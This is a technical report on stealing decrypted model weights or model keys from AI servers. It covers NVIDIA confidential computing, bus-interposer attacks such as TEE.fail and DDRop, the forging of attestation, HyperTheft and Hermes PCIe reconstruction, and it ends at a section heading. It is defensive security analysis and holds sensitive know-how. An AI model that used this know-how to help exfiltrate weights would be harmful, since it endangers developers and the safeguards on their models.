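# Recovering Decrypted Model Weights from Accelerator Memory by Physical and Side-Channel Attack

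## Where model weights are encrypted and where they are readable

A trained neural network consists mostly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that the network multiplies with its input to produce an output. Anyone who holds a copy of a large language model's weights can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards without its developer's help. Developers therefore use a short cryptographic key, called the model key, to encrypt the weights when they store or ship them.

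Model weights have to be decrypted before they are used. Large models run on accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), whose circuits multiply and add ordinary numbers. Homomorphic encryption is the best-known method for computing directly on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic, in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), judge such methods too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference, the running of a trained model. So while a model is in service, its plaintext weights (the decrypted, directly usable parameters) are somewhere in the machine.

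Physical attacks try to extract the decrypted copy of the weights, or the model key, using instruments attached to the hardware. Side-channel attacks use information that leaks through physical effects of computing, such as power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing. Both kinds of attack matter more as developers place models on machines they do not own. As of December 2026, NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI accelerators, offers AI labs a "Confidential Bare Metal" arrangement to run their models on another company's dedicated servers while keeping that company outside the trusted boundary.

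### From the encrypted file to the arithmetic unit

The table shows the path of one weight through an NVIDIA server with confidential computing mode switched on. This mode extends the trusted execution environment (TEE), which first appeared on CPUs, to the accelerator. A TEE is a hardware-isolated region meant to hide data from the machine's operator.

| Where the weight is | What is there | What protects it |
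|---|---|---|
| Storage | Ciphertext under the model key | Encryption |
| CPU-side TEE, inside the processor | Plaintext | Access control |
| Host memory private to the TEE | Ciphertext under a CPU memory key | Encryption |
| Staging buffer in shared host memory | Ciphertext under a session key | Encryption |
| PCIe, the link from CPU to accelerator | Ciphertext under a session key | Encryption |
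| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Plaintext | Access control |
| Cache, shared memory, registers, arithmetic units | Plaintext | Access control |
| NVLink, the link between accelerators | Plaintext on Hopper, ciphertext on Blackwell | Nothing on the Hopper link itself (open); encryption on Blackwell |

Encrypted weights need little protection in storage because the file can't be read without the model key. However, Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which someone copies the encrypted file and keeps it until the key leaks or the cipher is broken.

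A key management service, ideally under the model owner's control, holds the model key and releases it only after attestation, in which hardware provides a signed statement identifying itself and the software it is running. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the program inside the TEE sends the service an attestation document containing hashes of its own code and a new public key. The service checks the signature and the hashes, then encrypts the model key with that public key and sends it back, so only the attested program can decrypt it. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the same sequence, with the GPU's signed report bundled with the CPU's, and the check happens once, at startup.

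The TEE that receives the key is a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host's operating system cannot read. Intel and AMD processors both support this. The weights are now plaintext inside the CPU. When they move to host memory (the server's ordinary DDR4 or DDR5 modules), an encryption engine in the CPU's memory controller encrypts them under a key unique to that virtual machine. TEE.fail, an attack on the DDR5 bus, targets this layer of encryption.

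The GPU cannot read those private pages, so the virtual machine encrypts the weight again, under a session key it shares with the GPU, and copies the result to a staging buffer in unprotected host memory. NVIDIA's documents call this a bounce buffer. An administrator who copies the buffer gets only ciphertext, and a device recording the PCIe link gets the same ciphertext. An engine on the GPU then decrypts the weight and writes it to HBM, the stacked DRAM mounted beside the processor die inside the GPU's package.

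The GPU does not encrypt the weights again. To use a weight, it copies it from HBM into cache, then into the shared memory and registers next to the arithmetic units, and multiplies. These on-chip memories are far too small to hold a large model. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) lists 50 MB of second-level cache on NVIDIA's H100, against 80 GB of HBM. The weights therefore stay in HBM, and the GPU copies them onto the processor die repeatedly as the model runs.

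On this route, the confidential virtual machine handles the model key, the session keys and the weights, so someone who defeats the encryption of host memory may not need to attack the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key and the CPU forwards ciphertext. This would keep the plaintext weights out of the CPU and host memory, but they would still be in HBM.

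### NVIDIA's confidential computing mode

NVIDIA introduced its confidential computing mode with the Hopper generation of GPUs and kept it in Blackwell. Much of the implementation is closed, so Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, reconstructed the Hopper design from patents, talks, NVIDIA's papers and their own experiments. In the experiments, they modified the GPU's kernel module, the only open-source component, and logged what went through it. They give reasoned guesses about the parts they could not observe and label them as guesses.

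An administrator turns on confidential computing mode by changing a setting stored beside the GPU, and the change takes effect at the next reset. During that reset, the hardware locks the GPU's memory until firmware has wiped it. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, says this is meant to stop cold boot attacks, in which someone restarts a machine to read what the last user left in memory. The GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA.

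Next, the driver in the confidential virtual machine and a security processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which keeps the secret hidden even from someone who overhears every message. Both sides derive a set of keys from this secret. On the H100, Gu and colleagues count 32 keys just for the copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU. Each of the eight engines has four keys, because each direction of transfer has one key for user programs and another for the driver.

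The GPU then sets aside a large share of its memory, 90 percent in Gu and colleagues' example, as the compute protected region, and a firewall blocks direct access to it from the PCIe side. Weights enter through a copy engine, which decrypts them and checks that nobody has altered them. Data leaving the region passes through engines that encrypt it first. Once the compute engines work on protected memory, they cannot access anything outside it, and any attempt raises a fault. These measures restrict access to the weights but leave them unencrypted in the memory cells.

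Gu and colleagues tested the firewall from the operator's side. They read the entire 16 MB window of control registers on two H100s, one with confidential computing mode off and one with it on, in about 4.2 million reads. With the mode off, 7.94 percent of the reads returned a value; with it on, 99.78 percent returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned non-zero values. Most of these registers have no public documentation, and the researchers asked NVIDIA to explain the exposed ones. Because the test covered only registers, it provides little evidence of how well the firewall protects the weights themselves.

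They also found that an operator can still learn the timing and type of commands from the staging area. Headers and queue tables there are in plaintext, and in a log of 4,394 memory transfers, the 4,096-byte ones took noticeably longer than the small ones. None of the results show weights leaking through this side channel.

NVIDIA encrypts the transfers using AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that, with the key alone, the same message sent twice would produce the same ciphertext, and an observer could learn from the repetition. The engines therefore mix in a 96-bit value that changes with every message. Both ends keep count of this value, so a recorded message fails the check if replayed. Deterministic encryption has no such changing value, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

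The GPU has to pass its own attestation before it receives real model weights. NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each chip during manufacture. That key certifies a second key, derived on the chip, which signs a report of 64 records containing hashes of firmware and settings. A verifier compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. A passing report is good evidence that the chip is genuine, has the right firmware and has confidential computing mode switched on, but none of the report contents that Gu and colleagues describe would reveal an opened server case or a measuring instrument nearby.

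On Hopper, NVLink traffic between GPUs stays unencrypted even when eight of them serve one confidential virtual machine, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Two years earlier, Nertney had described encryption engines on all of the H100's paths in and out, but in an early-access document that warned that first releases might not support everything in it. Blackwell encrypts NVLink across up to eight GPUs. With a suitable CPU, it can also encrypt PCIe traffic in hardware as the data passes, so it no longer needs the staging buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe no corresponding change to HBM.

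### Why HBM holds plaintext

Public descriptions are inconsistent about whether Hopper encrypts GPU memory. Wang and Oswald mention memory encryption among its features, and Nertney and Mandakolathur refer in passing to keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories". Gu and colleagues, who are much more specific, say that the mode does not encrypt GPU memory at runtime and relies solely on access control to protect it. Their account should carry more weight because they explain the omission and it fits the rest of the design, including the need to wipe memory before another user gets the GPU.

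Their explanation is based on how the memory is packaged. A server's memory modules sit in sockets, so anyone who can open the case can insert a device between module and socket to record or alter the traffic. Engineers call this device an interposer, but "bus interposer" is clearer because HBM uses an unrelated part called a silicon interposer. HBM stacks have no socket and sit next to the processor die on the silicon interposer, a wiring layer that connects them inside the sealed package. An attacker would have to open the package to tap those wires. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's threat model excludes removing the package and probing the connection between the GPU cores and HBM, on the ground that such attacks are "highly impractical in real-world scenarios".

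In its 2023 and 2025 white papers, NVIDIA promises protection against "basic physical attacks", giving the example of interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory. Both papers put "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service out of scope. Neither scope list defines the boundary between basic and sophisticated attacks, or mentions opening the package or probing HBM. Gu and colleagues take those two to be sophisticated attacks, which is a natural reading, but a buyer could not derive it from the scope list alone.

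Speed is probably another reason NVIDIA leaves HBM unencrypted, although the reason stated in its threat model is impracticality. An encryption engine on HBM would have to keep up with every fetch of every weight. NVIDIA attributes the slowdown in its confidential mode, which has no such engine, to slower submission of work to the GPU and slower transfers from the CPU. In its 2026 benchmark of a 397-billion-parameter model on a Blackwell Ultra server, the mode reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5 percent, depending on the load. The advertised "up to 98%" of normal performance is therefore near the top of the measured range. Some other designers have weighed the tradeoff differently and encrypt their accelerators' external memory.

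NVIDIA's published material does not make clear whether its newest generation encrypts data in HBM. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, encrypts every bus. NVIDIA's product page describes protecting "GPU execution, memory, and register states". Protection can mean access control, as it does on Hopper, and neither description mentions encrypting data in HBM.

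Excluding sophisticated physical attacks matters most for models with dangerous capabilities. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels and reserves the top two for such models, whose likely thieves include states. At those levels, RAND recommends a TEE with protections against physical attacks. A mode that excludes sophisticated ones only partly meets that recommendation.

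### Three attackers

The risk from plaintext in HBM depends on who is trying to read it. A co-tenant is another customer who runs software without special rights on the same machine, or on the same GPU at another time. They can send the hardware ordinary instructions, time the responses, and look for data that an earlier user left in memory. In the pass-through modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, a confidential virtual machine has whole GPUs to itself, so a co-tenant's best chances are on neighbouring hardware or after the GPU is reassigned. Access control and memory wiping are suitable defences against co-tenants, provided they work.

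An operator with administrator rights is a far stronger attacker, and the one confidential computing is meant to stop. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* says a model owner cannot trust the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or the root administrator. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, this attacker can rewrite the GPU's firmware chip, change the GPU's settings, move the GPU from one virtual machine to another and record traffic on the PCIe link. NVIDIA defends against these attacks with signed firmware, attestation, encrypted transfers and the memory firewall. It also disables the debugging port, limits the server's remote-management processor to basic health data, and disables the performance counters because their counts of the chip's internal activity could be a side channel.

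Someone with physical access to the hardware can measure the chip's power draw, place an antenna over it, or cut into the package, and a firewall can't prevent any of this. Wang and Oswald divide fault-injection attacks into non-invasive methods, which leave the chip intact, semi-invasive methods, which expose part of it, and invasive methods, such as placing tiny probes on its circuits. The same categories are useful for attacks that only read data. Wang and Oswald also note that GPUs tend to give off more observable signals than CPUs because they use more power and move more data.

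To find weights in HBM, a bench attacker needs a machine that is running, has passed attestation and has received the model key. An accelerator soon loses the contents of its memory without power, so an unpowered chip stolen from a rack contains no model. A legitimate operator can get a machine into the required state, which makes the attack more practical when models run on customers' premises. The administrator and the bench attacker may then work for the same organisation, with months available and no outsider watching the room.

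### Sizes, and why fixed weights are easier to steal

A model with one trillion 8-bit weights occupies 10¹² bytes, or 1 TB. This is a realistic size, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. A Blackwell Ultra GPU has 288 GB of HBM, according to Supermicro's *Secure AI*, so three GPUs hold 864 GB, which is too little, and four hold 1,152 GB. If only 90 percent of each GPU's memory lies in the protected region, four provide about 1,037 GB, which leaves about 37 GB for the working data of all users' conversations. Four is therefore the minimum, and a real service would probably use more. An attacker who opens one of four packages gets at most about a quarter of the model.

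The model key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, and the weights are about 31 billion times larger. Someone who already has the encrypted file needs only the key, which is why several of the known attacks target keys. One wrong bit in the key turns the whole decrypted file into noise, though an attacker who suspects a small error can try nearby keys until one works. By contrast, a copy of the weights with scattered small errors may still run tolerably well. Wang and Oswald note that machine-learning workloads on GPUs are resilient to random faults, though not to precisely targeted ones.

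The bulk copy of the weights is very large, but it does not change, which helps the attacker. A user's prompt exists once, for seconds, and an eavesdropper who misses it cannot try again. A developer may keep the same weights in service for months, so an attacker can repeat a failed reading or continue a partial one. An attacker who copies 1 percent of the model per day would have all of it in a hundred days, because the parts copied earlier would still be correct.

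An attacker can also reduce noise by averaging repeated recordings of a signal. If the random error in each recording is independent, averaging N recordings shrinks the error by a factor of √N, so 10,000 recordings shrink it by a factor of 100. An accelerator in service produces these repetitions in normal operation. A model that reads all its weights for every step of text it generates, at 20 steps a second, reads each weight about 155 million times in 90 days. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token (a word or piece of a word). The model in NVIDIA's benchmark activates 17 billion of its 397 billion, so it reads a given weight less often, but still a very large number of times over months of varied traffic.

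Averaging removes random error but not systematic error, such as the constant influence of neighbouring circuits, and it requires the attacker to know which moment in each recording corresponds to which weight. If the defender deploys a new version of the model, part of an unfinished copy becomes outdated. Changing the model key does not have this effect, because it changes the stored ciphertext but not the plaintext that the accelerator loads into HBM.

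## Recording the server's main memory bus

The wires between a server's CPU and its memory modules are the easiest part of the weights' path to reach, because a bus interposer fits into a module's socket. A protected program's data crosses these wires only as ciphertext, but the encryption does not hide repeated data, and researchers have used this weakness to extract signing keys from recent Intel and AMD servers.

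### What an interposer records

To fetch data, the CPU sends a command and an address to a memory module, which returns the data on separate wires. A recording interposer passes these signals through and sends a copy to a logic analyser, an instrument that stores digital signals. The analyser produces a time-stamped list of reads and writes, with their addresses and ciphertext. Reads served from the CPU's own cache don't appear in the list because they never cross the bus.

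An attacker can infer secrets from memory addresses. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded only commands and addresses from a desktop processor with Intel's SGX, which protects one program's memory in a region called an enclave. They ran a spell checker in the enclave and showed how to infer a document's words from the parts of the dictionary that the program looked up. This method reveals little about model weights because ordinary neural networks follow the same sequence of operations and memory accesses whatever their weights are, as Yuan, Liu and colleagues explain in *HyperTheft* (2024). To recover the weights, an attacker has to learn something from the ciphertext itself.

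### How deterministic encryption leaks

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are the technologies behind confidential virtual machines. Both encrypt memory with AES in blocks of 16 bytes, and Yuan and colleagues give the general formula. For a value v at address a, the encryption engine first computes a mask from the address, m = T(a), and then the ciphertext:

c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m

Here P is encryption under the secret key, and ⊕ (exclusive or) flips each bit of one string where the other has a 1. Intel uses a version called AES-XTS. The mask makes equal values at different addresses produce different ciphertexts. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so writing the same value to the same address twice sends the same 16 bytes of ciphertext across the bus both times.

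An eavesdropper can use these repetitions to build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to values. Suppose a program keeps a yes-or-no flag at one address and the rest of the block stays constant. Only two ciphertexts appear there, so an eavesdropper who knows which one means yes can read every later write without the encryption key. The dictionary works only at that address and only until the memory key changes. It also needs an entry for every value the block might hold, which is why Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the method as reading "low entropy data", meaning data with few likely values.

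Randomized encryption would remove the repetitions by mixing in something new at every write. Yuan and colleagues attribute the deterministic design to the extra space and delay that counters would need in a large memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) calls this design a step back from SGX on desktop processors that Intel accepted to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

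### From repeated ciphertext to a signing key

A 256-bit key has too many possible values to list in a dictionary, but it can leak when a program computes with it. Attestation reports carry elliptic-curve digital signatures. Multiplying a public point G on the curve by a secret number k is easy, but recovering k from the product kG is infeasible.

In ECDSA, a standard signature scheme, the signer picks a fresh random k for every signature and computes kG. One coordinate of that point gives the first half of the signature, r. The second half is:

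s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n

where h is a hash of the message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. Anyone checking the signature knows r, s and h. Someone who also learns k can rearrange the equation to get the private key:

d = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod n

One leaked k is therefore enough to reveal the permanent key.

To compute kG quickly, programs split k into w-bit pieces and prepare a table of 2ʷ multiples of G. For each piece, the program fetches the matching entry and adds it to a running total. With 4-bit pieces, a 256-bit k takes 64 lookups in a table of 16 entries. The eavesdropper only has to tell these 16 entries apart, although each is a long number that looks random. Chuang and colleagues build a dictionary of the entries' ciphertexts, watch which entry the program fetches at each step, and read off k piece by piece. They recovered an Intel attestation key by recording a single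 signing operation.

Careful programmers write cryptographic software in "constant-time" style, so neither its timing nor the addresses it uses depend on the key. The dictionary attack still works because the value the program fetches depends on k.

### TEE.fail

Chuang and colleagues, mostly at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, disclosed TEE.fail in October 2025. They describe it as the first attack of this kind on servers with DDR5, the current generation of memory. They built their interposer for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment and simple tools, and used it on servers with Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. The price excludes the server and the expert labour needed to work out how Intel's processors spread data over their memory modules.

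A server divides its memory among several channels, each with its own wires. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX or TDX, which means 16 channels with DDR5, and the interposer observes only one. The attackers therefore needed control of the operating system. They changed its kernel so that the data they wanted crossed the observed channel, instead of staying in cache, when the analyser was ready. An operator with administrator rights has this control, but a technician with access only to the hardware would need help.

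On Intel machines, SGX and TDX attestation both depend on an enclave that holds a provisioning certification key, which certifies the keys that sign attestation reports. The researchers extracted this certification key from a machine with Intel's "UpToDate" status, the rating for a fully trusted platform. They could then certify their own signing keys and produce valid reports for software running without protection. One affected system was BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. A dishonest operator of that system could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

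AMD's Zen 5 processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory. AMD added it after earlier attacks collected ciphertext through software. It does not block the interposer, which reads the same ciphertext from the memory bus. On AMD, the researchers extracted signing keys from the constant-time ECDSA code of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. This exposes an application's keys but does not by itself let an attacker forge AMD's attestation.

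The researchers also extracted an application key directly from an SGX enclave. Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private contracts in enclaves, has one master key that all its validating machines share. The researchers could have requested this key with a forged attestation. Instead, they recorded the memory traffic of one machine's enclave and recovered its private key for elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman exchanges, which gave them the master key. Because this attack didn't need a forged attestation, better protection for Intel's attestation enclaves would not have stopped it.

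TEE.fail affected NVIDIA's protection indirectly. The researchers examined dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software in TDX virtual machines, and found that they could present a GPU attestation from another computer as their own. The attestation was genuine but did not reliably show which computer was running the workload. Combined with a forged TDX report, it let the researchers run a notebook-hosting tool and a language-model front end without any TEE protection while both passed the NVIDIA check. TEE.fail did not extract a GPU's attestation key or read HBM, whose traffic never crosses the host memory bus.

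### Other interposers and the $170,000 estimate

TEE.fail extended WireTap, an attack on DDR4, the previous generation of memory. Researchers from the same universities had published WireTap weeks earlier. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, came out at about the same time. DDRop followed in September 2026.

| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Reported equipment cost | Main result |
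|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (2019) | DDR4 | Records addresses | $170,000 for one commercial analyser | Secrets inferred from memory accesses |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Records ciphertext | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Redirects memory accesses | Under €50 | Read and write access to SGX-protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Records ciphertext | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key; application keys on Intel and AMD |
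| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Discards writes | "Low-cost", no figure given | Forged Intel TDX attestation |

WireTap uses the same kind of dictionary as TEE.fail. Cyber Security News puts WireTap's budget at less than $1,000, which a hobbyist could afford. Keysight (2025), a test equipment maker, puts the cost of the interposers for WireTap and Battering RAM at $50 to $1,000.

Chuang and colleagues contrast their budget with an earlier figure of about $170,000, which they call vastly overestimated. That figure is the purchase price of the most expensive model in Lee and colleagues' survey of commercial analysers, which also lists two others for rent at $6,500 and $8,000 a month. A well-funded attacker could therefore have started for a few thousand dollars in 2019. The recent work lowered the price further and, more importantly, showed that old equipment not designed for the purpose can record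 a modern server's memory.

Battering RAM uses an interposer that makes two addresses lead to the same memory cells, so software can reach protected data through an address the processor does not guard. It does not use a dictionary. Intel (2025) acknowledges that this gives "arbitrary read/write access" to SGX-protected memory. KU Leuven says the module costs less than 50 euros and the attacker needs only limited physical access to the motherboard.

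*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes to the command bus make the address trick impractical on DDR5. Its interposer instead drops selected writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. The old data decrypts correctly because the encryption cannot check that memory is current. DDRop affects TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX. It too requires control of the server (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and had to slow the memory bus, which a defender might notice. DDRop's is a compact board that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install.

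### Could an eavesdropper read the weights themselves?

Weights cross the host memory bus on their way to the GPU, under the same deterministic encryption that exposed the signing keys, and recording them is feasible. By Lee and colleagues' figures, the data wires of one DDR4 channel carry up to 17.88 GiB per second, so an analyser with 64 GiB of storage fills in 3.6 seconds. About 15 such recordings would cover a 1 TB model, and an operator can reload the model as often as needed.

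The difficulty is turning the recorded ciphertext into numbers. A 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights, and a dictionary needs an entry for every likely combination of all eight. Trained weights cluster near zero, so each one carries less than 16 bits of uncertainty. If the weights follow a bell curve, the uncertainty is about 10.5 bits in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, and about 13.5 bits in the older half-precision format. A middling value of 12.3 bits gives:

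8 × 12.3 ≈ 98 bits per block

A dictionary would need about 2⁹⁸, or 3 × 10²⁹, entries. At a billion entries per second, building it would take roughly ten trillion years, and it would work at only one address. With the bfloat16 estimate of 84 bits per block, it would still take about 600 million years. Storing each weight in fewer bits hardly helps the eavesdropper, because more weights then fit in each block. These estimates treat neighbouring weights as independent. Any pattern among the weights would lower them, but only a very strong pattern would make a dictionary practical.

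Recording the bus for longer does not help either. The recording has no noise to average away, and the same data encrypted under the same key at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The eavesdropper can learn that a block did not change between two versions of a model, or recognise a block of zeros if they have seen one encrypted at that address, but neither reveals the values that make a model worth stealing.

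This protection applies only to attackers who have to guess the plaintext. Battering RAM gets the processor to handle protected data for the attacker, so the number of possible values doesn't matter. It worked on SGX enclaves with DDR4, whereas NVIDIA's confidential computing mode relies on confidential virtual machines. DDRop is closer to that case, because De Meulemeester and colleagues used it to put a TDX virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host inspect the machine's private memory. An attacker who could do this while a model was loading could read the weights in bulk. This would extend their result to a new target, but the possibility makes DDRop more worrying for weights than TEE.fail.

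### HyperTheft's substitute weights

Yuan and colleagues studied networks running inside a CPU's TEE and found a way to learn something about them from ciphertext without reading any weights. The program loads the weights before it starts computing, so writing them causes no useful repetition. But as the network runs, it keeps writing intermediate results to memory, and some of these repeat. Each repetition means that two successive values at an address were equal, which depends partly on the weights. They record a 1 for each repetition and a 0 for each change, and join the results into one trace.

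This is far too little information to solve for the original weights, so Yuan and colleagues instead train a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. Its encoder compresses the trace to 64 numbers, and a set of decoders expands those numbers into weights for each layer of a substitute model. The hypernetwork trains on traces from the attacker's own networks, which do other tasks with the same type of input, such as telling apart digits that the victim's task does not include. The training objective depends only on how well the substitute performs the task, not on how closely its weights match the originals. Training takes about seven and a half hours on one consumer GPU.

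The victims were mainly image classifiers: LeNet, ResNet, VGG, SqueezeNet, MobileNet, DenseNet and the self-attention layers of a Vision Transformer (ViT). They also included an LSTM, a network for sequences, that predicted stock prices. Yuan and colleagues generated more than 8,000 sets of weights and report accuracies of 77 to 97 percent. On two-class tasks with small natural images, for example, substitutes for ResNet scored 78 to 82 percent, against 90 to 95 percent for the originals. On one harder test, with ten classes, a single small substitute for ResNet scored 68 to 73 percent, below the reported range. Combining the votes of 21 substitutes raised accuracy to 91 to 94 percent.

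HyperTheft leaks what a network can do, but it differs from the theft of a large language model in several ways. Its substitutes are different models from the victims, usually simpler, with different weights. It used simulated traces for every victim except ViT, because the tool for collecting real ones did not work with current AMD firmware. The paper reports that simulated and real traces matched on the programs where they could be compared. For ViT, HyperTheft recovered only the attention layers and assumed that the rest of the network was public.

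Vocabulary size is another obstacle. HyperTheft handles a task with k classes by building k separate yes-or-no models, so it would need 100,000 substitutes for a language model whose vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens. And when a model runs on an accelerator, its intermediate results stay mainly in HBM and on-chip memory, which an interposer on the host memory bus cannot record. A later paper, *CipherSteal* (2025), uses the same kind of leak to recover a network's inputs, which threatens users' privacy more than the developer's weights.

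Yuan and colleagues justify their approach partly by saying that one to five wrong weights among ten million can ruin a network. In the experiments they cite, attackers deliberately altered the most damaging bits, so the results do not show that a copy with a few random errors would be useless. The stronger reason to settle for substitutes is that the trace contains too little information about the exact weights.

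### Why the model key is the better target

The model key fills only two blocks of memory, but it is no easier to look up in a dictionary than the weights are, because each of its blocks has 128 random bits, more uncertainty than a block of weights has. An eavesdropper gets further by attacking the exchange that delivers the key.

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the key management service encrypts the model key with the public key in the attestation document. The matching private key stays in the confidential virtual machine. If the private key belongs to an elliptic-curve scheme and the program's arithmetic uses lookup tables, an eavesdropper may be able to recover it from memory traffic, as happened with the Secret Network enclave. An eavesdropper who recovers the private key can decrypt the service's message and obtain the model key.

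An attacker could also obtain the model key by forging attestation. With a stolen Intel certification key, the attacker can write a report that names the approved software but contains the attacker's own public key. If the service does not check which physical machine it is dealing with, it sends the model key to the attacker. A service that also demands a GPU report might accept a borrowed one, as the applications built on dstack did. TEE.fail tested neither route against an AI company's key service, but both follow from its results.

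The operator usually already has the encrypted weight file on the server's storage, so with the model key they can recover an exact copy, including the names and shapes of its parts. They do not have to open an accelerator or piece together fragments from several GPUs, and they no longer need the interposer once they have the key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose an alternative, sending the model key only to the accelerator, that would remove much of this risk. The secret half of the key exchange would stay inside the GPU, and an attacker would need to forge or steal a GPU's attestation key, which TEE.fail did not do. In current systems, an attacker could also try to recover the session keys that the confidential virtual machine shares with the GPU from host memory, then use them to decrypt a recording of the weights crossing PCIe.

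### Intel's and AMD's replies

Both manufacturers accept the findings but say they do not promise that their products will stop such attacks. Intel says that AES-XTS memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against someone with physical access. It says its 2021 paper stated these limits, and it does not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. For Battering RAM, it recommends an optional integrity mode on newer processors, which helps against redirected memory accesses. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption engine in existing CPUs.

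AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that it plans no mitigation.

The security writer Bruce Schneier objects to this position in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), arguing that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to protect against. Chuang and colleagues attribute the problem partly to how customers use the technology. Server TEEs assume that the data centre operator keeps the hardware physically secure, but many applications use them precisely to avoid trusting the operator.

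The manufacturers' documents support Intel and AMD on what they promised, but someone buying a complete AI server gets conflicting promises. NVIDIA's white papers list interposers on DDR memory among the basic physical attacks that its confidential computing protects against. Yet that memory belongs to the CPU, and the companies that make the CPU and its encryption engine exclude the same attack from their protections. Intel advises customers to find out how well a platform is physically protected, and says that owners can use platform certificates to show which machines they control. If a model runs on a customer's own premises, such a certificate can identify the machine, but the developer still has to trust the customer not to open it.

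## Recording PCIe traffic and rebuilding a model from raw bytes

The weights travel from host memory to the accelerator over PCIe, the link between the CPU and the accelerator. Without confidential computing mode they travel in plaintext, and in 2020 researchers rebuilt whole neural networks from recordings of this traffic. Confidential computing mode now blocks that attack by encrypting the traffic. However, anyone who copies a model's bytes from memory, including directly from HBM, still has to turn them into a working model.

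### What crosses the link

Serving software copies the weights to the accelerator at startup, and they stay in the accelerator's memory until the software stops. In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) measured PCIe traffic on NVIDIA L40S cards running language models. Traffic peaked at 6 GB per second during loading, on a link that can carry 32 GB per second, and fell much lower once the model was answering requests. The later traffic is mostly commands, incoming text and outgoing tokens.

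An eavesdropper therefore has to record while the model is loading, which an operator can arrange by restarting the server. If a 1 TB model is split evenly across four GPUs, each with its own link, 250 GB crosses each link, which takes about 42 seconds at 6 GB per second. A recorder on one link gets a quarter of the model.

### Hermes

In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) considered a company that sells its model inside a machine on the customer's premises. They assumed that the CPU side and the GPU were each well protected, so they put a commercial PCIe recorder on the link between the two.

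The recording contains the weights, but they are unlabeled. NVIDIA does not document the format of its GPU commands, packets arrive out of order, and only 1 to 2 percent of them are useful. When a small digit-recognition network classified one image, the link carried about 1.08 million packets that looked relevant, and the researchers needed about 20,000 of them.

To prepare, they ran networks they already knew on the same kinds of GPU and learned to recognise the commands that copy data and those that start a computation. A GPU uses different small programs, called kernels, for different types of layer, so they also compiled a table matching kernels to layer types.

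Zhu and colleagues then recorded the traffic while the victim network classified a single image. Each start command contains the memory addresses of the kernel's inputs and outputs. They matched one kernel's outputs to another's inputs to recover how the layers connect, and used the table to identify each layer's type. To find a layer's weights, they worked back from its start command to the copy command that had delivered the data.

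They tested the digit-recognition network (544,522 parameters) and two other image classifiers, VGG16 (15 million) and ResNet-20 (274,442), on three consumer graphics cards. Reconstruction took 5 to 17 minutes. On 10,000 test images, each copy had exactly the same accuracy as its original (98.25, 93.59 and 91.45 percent). The copies lacked dropout layers, which are active only during training.

A model with a trillion parameters is about 67,000 times larger than the largest of these networks. In 2020, the recorder held 4 GB in each direction, and Zhu and colleagues report that a 500 MB version of VGG16 would slightly overflow it, because commands and other overhead took up far more space than the weights. They suggest a recorder with 64 GB of storage, or recording the model in several passes and merging the layers. Even with 64 GB, a 250 GB share of a model would need at least four passes.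 Multiple passes are feasible because the weights do not change between restarts, but the experiments did not include a language model or a model spread over several GPUs.

### What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

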